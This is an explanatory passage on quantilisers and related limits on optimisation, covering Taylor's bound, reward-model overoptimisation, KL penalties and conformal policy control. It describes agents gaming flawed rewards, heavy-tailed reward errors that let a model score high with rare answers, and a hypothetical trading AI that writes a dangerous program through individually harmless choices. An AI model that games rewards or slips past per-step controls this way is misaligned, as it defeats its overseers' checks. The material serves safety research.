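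Suppose human apprentices look after the cauldron, and one in 10,000 of them floods the workshop. If a flood costs 1, their expected cost is 0.0001. A quantilising broom with $q = 0.01$ has an expected cost of at most 0.01, or one flood in 100 attempts. A maximiser that had found the same plans would flood the workshop every time.

In the table, we also suppose the apprentices' plans range evenly from certain failure to certain success. The last column is the quantiliser's average success rate minus the bound on floods, which is the lowest total value the designers can count on.

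| $q$ | Bits of optimisation | Most the expected flood cost can be | Average success rate | Guaranteed total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.4999 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.949 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.8995 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 1 | 0.99995 | About 0 |

The number of bits is log₂(1/$q$), the KL divergence of the quantiliser from the trusted distribution. Each extra bit halves $q$, which doubles the bound. Beyond a certain point, an extra bit improves the success rate only slightly but still doubles the possible damage. In this example, a $q$ of about 0.014, or roughly 6 bits, gives the best guarantee.

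The doubling applies to the bound, and actual harm may change by a different amount or even fall. If the apprentices flooded the workshop through deliberate attempts to keep the cauldron full, those plans may all be in the top 1 per cent, and the quantiliser does flood the workshop once in 100 attempts. If the floods happened because clumsy apprentices knocked the cauldron over, those plans rank near the bottom. The quantiliser then never floods the workshop, and it is safer than the apprentices because it optimises harder.

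Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under the same guarantee. A rule that makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $Q$ breaks the bound if all the cost lies in that action. Any rule that keeps the bound for every possible cost must therefore give each action $a$ a probability of at most $Q(a)/q$. Such a rule gets the most utility by giving the best actions as much probability as the limits allow.

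The bound also helps with the problem of satisficers that build maximisers. If people would almost never hand the job to a maximiser, a quantiliser will rarely do so either.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Choosing the trusted distribution is difficult. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but asks where trusted distributions would come from. One possibility is to predict what a person would do, but a very good predictor might be almost certain of a single action, leaving the quantiliser little to choose from. If the predictor is poor, the other actions it considers possible reflect its mistakes more than the range of things people do.

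Treating every plan as equally likely is simple but unsafe. With the 1,024 plans described earlier, a plan drawn directly from the trusted distribution would nearly always damage the workshop. The appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the paper's analysis to quantilisers. With a uniform distribution over outcomes, a quantiliser is as retargetable as a satisficer.

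Another difficulty is that ordinary actions can have large unintended effects. Suppose half of these actions eventually do 1,000 units of harm and the other half do 1,000 units of good. The harm and good cancel out on average, but the expected cost under $Q$ is 500, because the cost is never negative and so excludes the benefits. With $q = 0.01$, the bound is then 50,000, which is useless. The quantiliser might also keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

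Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds the best strategy under different assumptions about such hidden effects. Quantilising gives the best guarantee if hidden benefits are limited and hidden harms are not. If harms are limited and benefits are not, either imitation or full optimisation is better. If neither is limited, only exact imitation gives any guarantee.

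Repeated choices weaken the bound further. Suppose an agent with $q = 1/8$ makes two choices, and harm occurs only if it picks from the top eighth both times. Under the trusted distribution, this happens in one of every 64 pairs on average. An agent that quantilises each choice separately always picks from the top eighth, so the harm is 64 times more likely. If the agent instead quantilises the pair as a whole, the harm is at most 8 times more likely. The factor of 8 also holds for separate choices if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each choice.

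Taylor gives an extreme example of costs that don't add up this way. A trading AI either buys or sells one share every minute, and people consider each equally likely. Another computer records these decisions as 1s and 0s, and after a million of them it runs the result as a program. By choosing when to buy and sell, the AI could write the code of a dangerous AI. With $q = 1/2$, no single decision becomes more than twice as likely as before, but the whole sequence could become $2^{1,000,000}$ times as likely, because each step can add one bit of optimisation and the bits accumulate over a long task.

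Quantilising a whole task at once avoids this problem, but makes good plans hard to find. The obvious method is to draw many plans from the trusted distribution and pick one at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q = 0.01$, a few hundred draws may be enough, but with $q = 10^{-9}$ the agent would need billions. Forethought calls training a quantiliser an open problem in a discussion of its own proposal.

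Carey tested quantilisers on three video-game tasks, using recordings of human play and a flawed reward for each. In one task, a car had to get out of a valley, and the reward was for being far to the right. An agent trained to maximise this reward stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce for ever.

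The quantilisers beat the maximisers by the true measure in all three tasks, but they beat simple imitation only in the hopping task. There, the strictest quantiliser, with $q = 0.01$, did much better than imitation, while those with a larger $q$ improved little on it. In the other two tasks the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Oddly, one of these was pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The amount of data is also a practical limitation, since the best 1 per cent of the 3,835 hopping recordings is only about 38.

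### KL penalties in language models

Developers of language models already use a limit that resembles quantilising. They often train a model to earn a high score from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. To stop the trained model from drifting too far from its earlier version, they subtract a penalty and maximise

$$E_P[r] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

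where $r$ is the predicted reward, $P$ is the trained model's distribution over answers and $Q$ is the earlier model's. The best possible $P$ is proportional to $Q(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}$ if we measure the divergence in nats.

In a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a reader points out this similarity and argues that the more important part of Taylor's work is her proof that no other rule does better. A quantiliser limits how much more likely each action can become, whereas KL divergence is an average over all actions. Suppose an answer has a probability of $2^{-100}$ under the earlier model, and the trained model gives it 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is only about 0.9 bits. A quantiliser with a full bit of optimisation would in practice never give that answer, because its probability could be at most $2^{-99}$.

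Best-of-$n$ sampling is closer to quantilising in this respect, because it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as drawing a single sample does. The best of 100 samples therefore has the same bound on expected harm as a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$.

An early experiment measured what happens when this kind of optimisation goes too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the smaller models. The true score rose at first and later fell, even as the imitation's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the true score roughly followed

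$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, which is the best of about 150 samples. It falls back to its starting value at 16 nats, the best of about 24 million. Larger reward models with more training data allowed more optimisation before the decline. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not give a better true score at the same divergence.

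*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward by occasionally giving answers whose reward is far too high. As with the answer of probability $2^{-100}$, this need not add much to the KL divergence, and the answers may be no better on average than those of the earlier model. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty leads to better answers. The researchers found that the errors of existing reward models appeared to be light-tailed, but warned that those of future sources of reward might not be.

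More recent work returns to limiting each action. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a safe policy and a more ambitious, untested one. To estimate the ambitious policy's risk before anyone uses it, they record how often the safe policy's actions break a rule, giving more weight to actions the ambitious policy would take more often. They then limit how much more likely any action may become than under the safe policy. They start with a strict limit and relax it as long as the estimated risk, plus a margin for limited data, stays below a level the user chooses. In use, the system randomly rejects some of the ambitious policy's proposals to stay within the limit.

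In the cauldron example, a user who accepts one flood in 100 attempts could let a quantiliser make each action at most 100 times as likely. The new method could allow a larger increase if the records showed that floods came from actions the ambitious policy avoids. When Prinster and colleagues used it to design biological molecules, a moderate limit on risk sometimes improved the results, because the system wasted fewer tests on designs that could not work.

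The method assumes that the world still responds to actions as it did when the records were made. It also needs enough records. If only one apprentice in 10,000 causes a flood, a few thousand records will probably contain no floods, and the margin for limited data has to cover the risk. The method controls only the harm that people chose to record, whereas Taylor's bound also applies to harm that nobody noticed.
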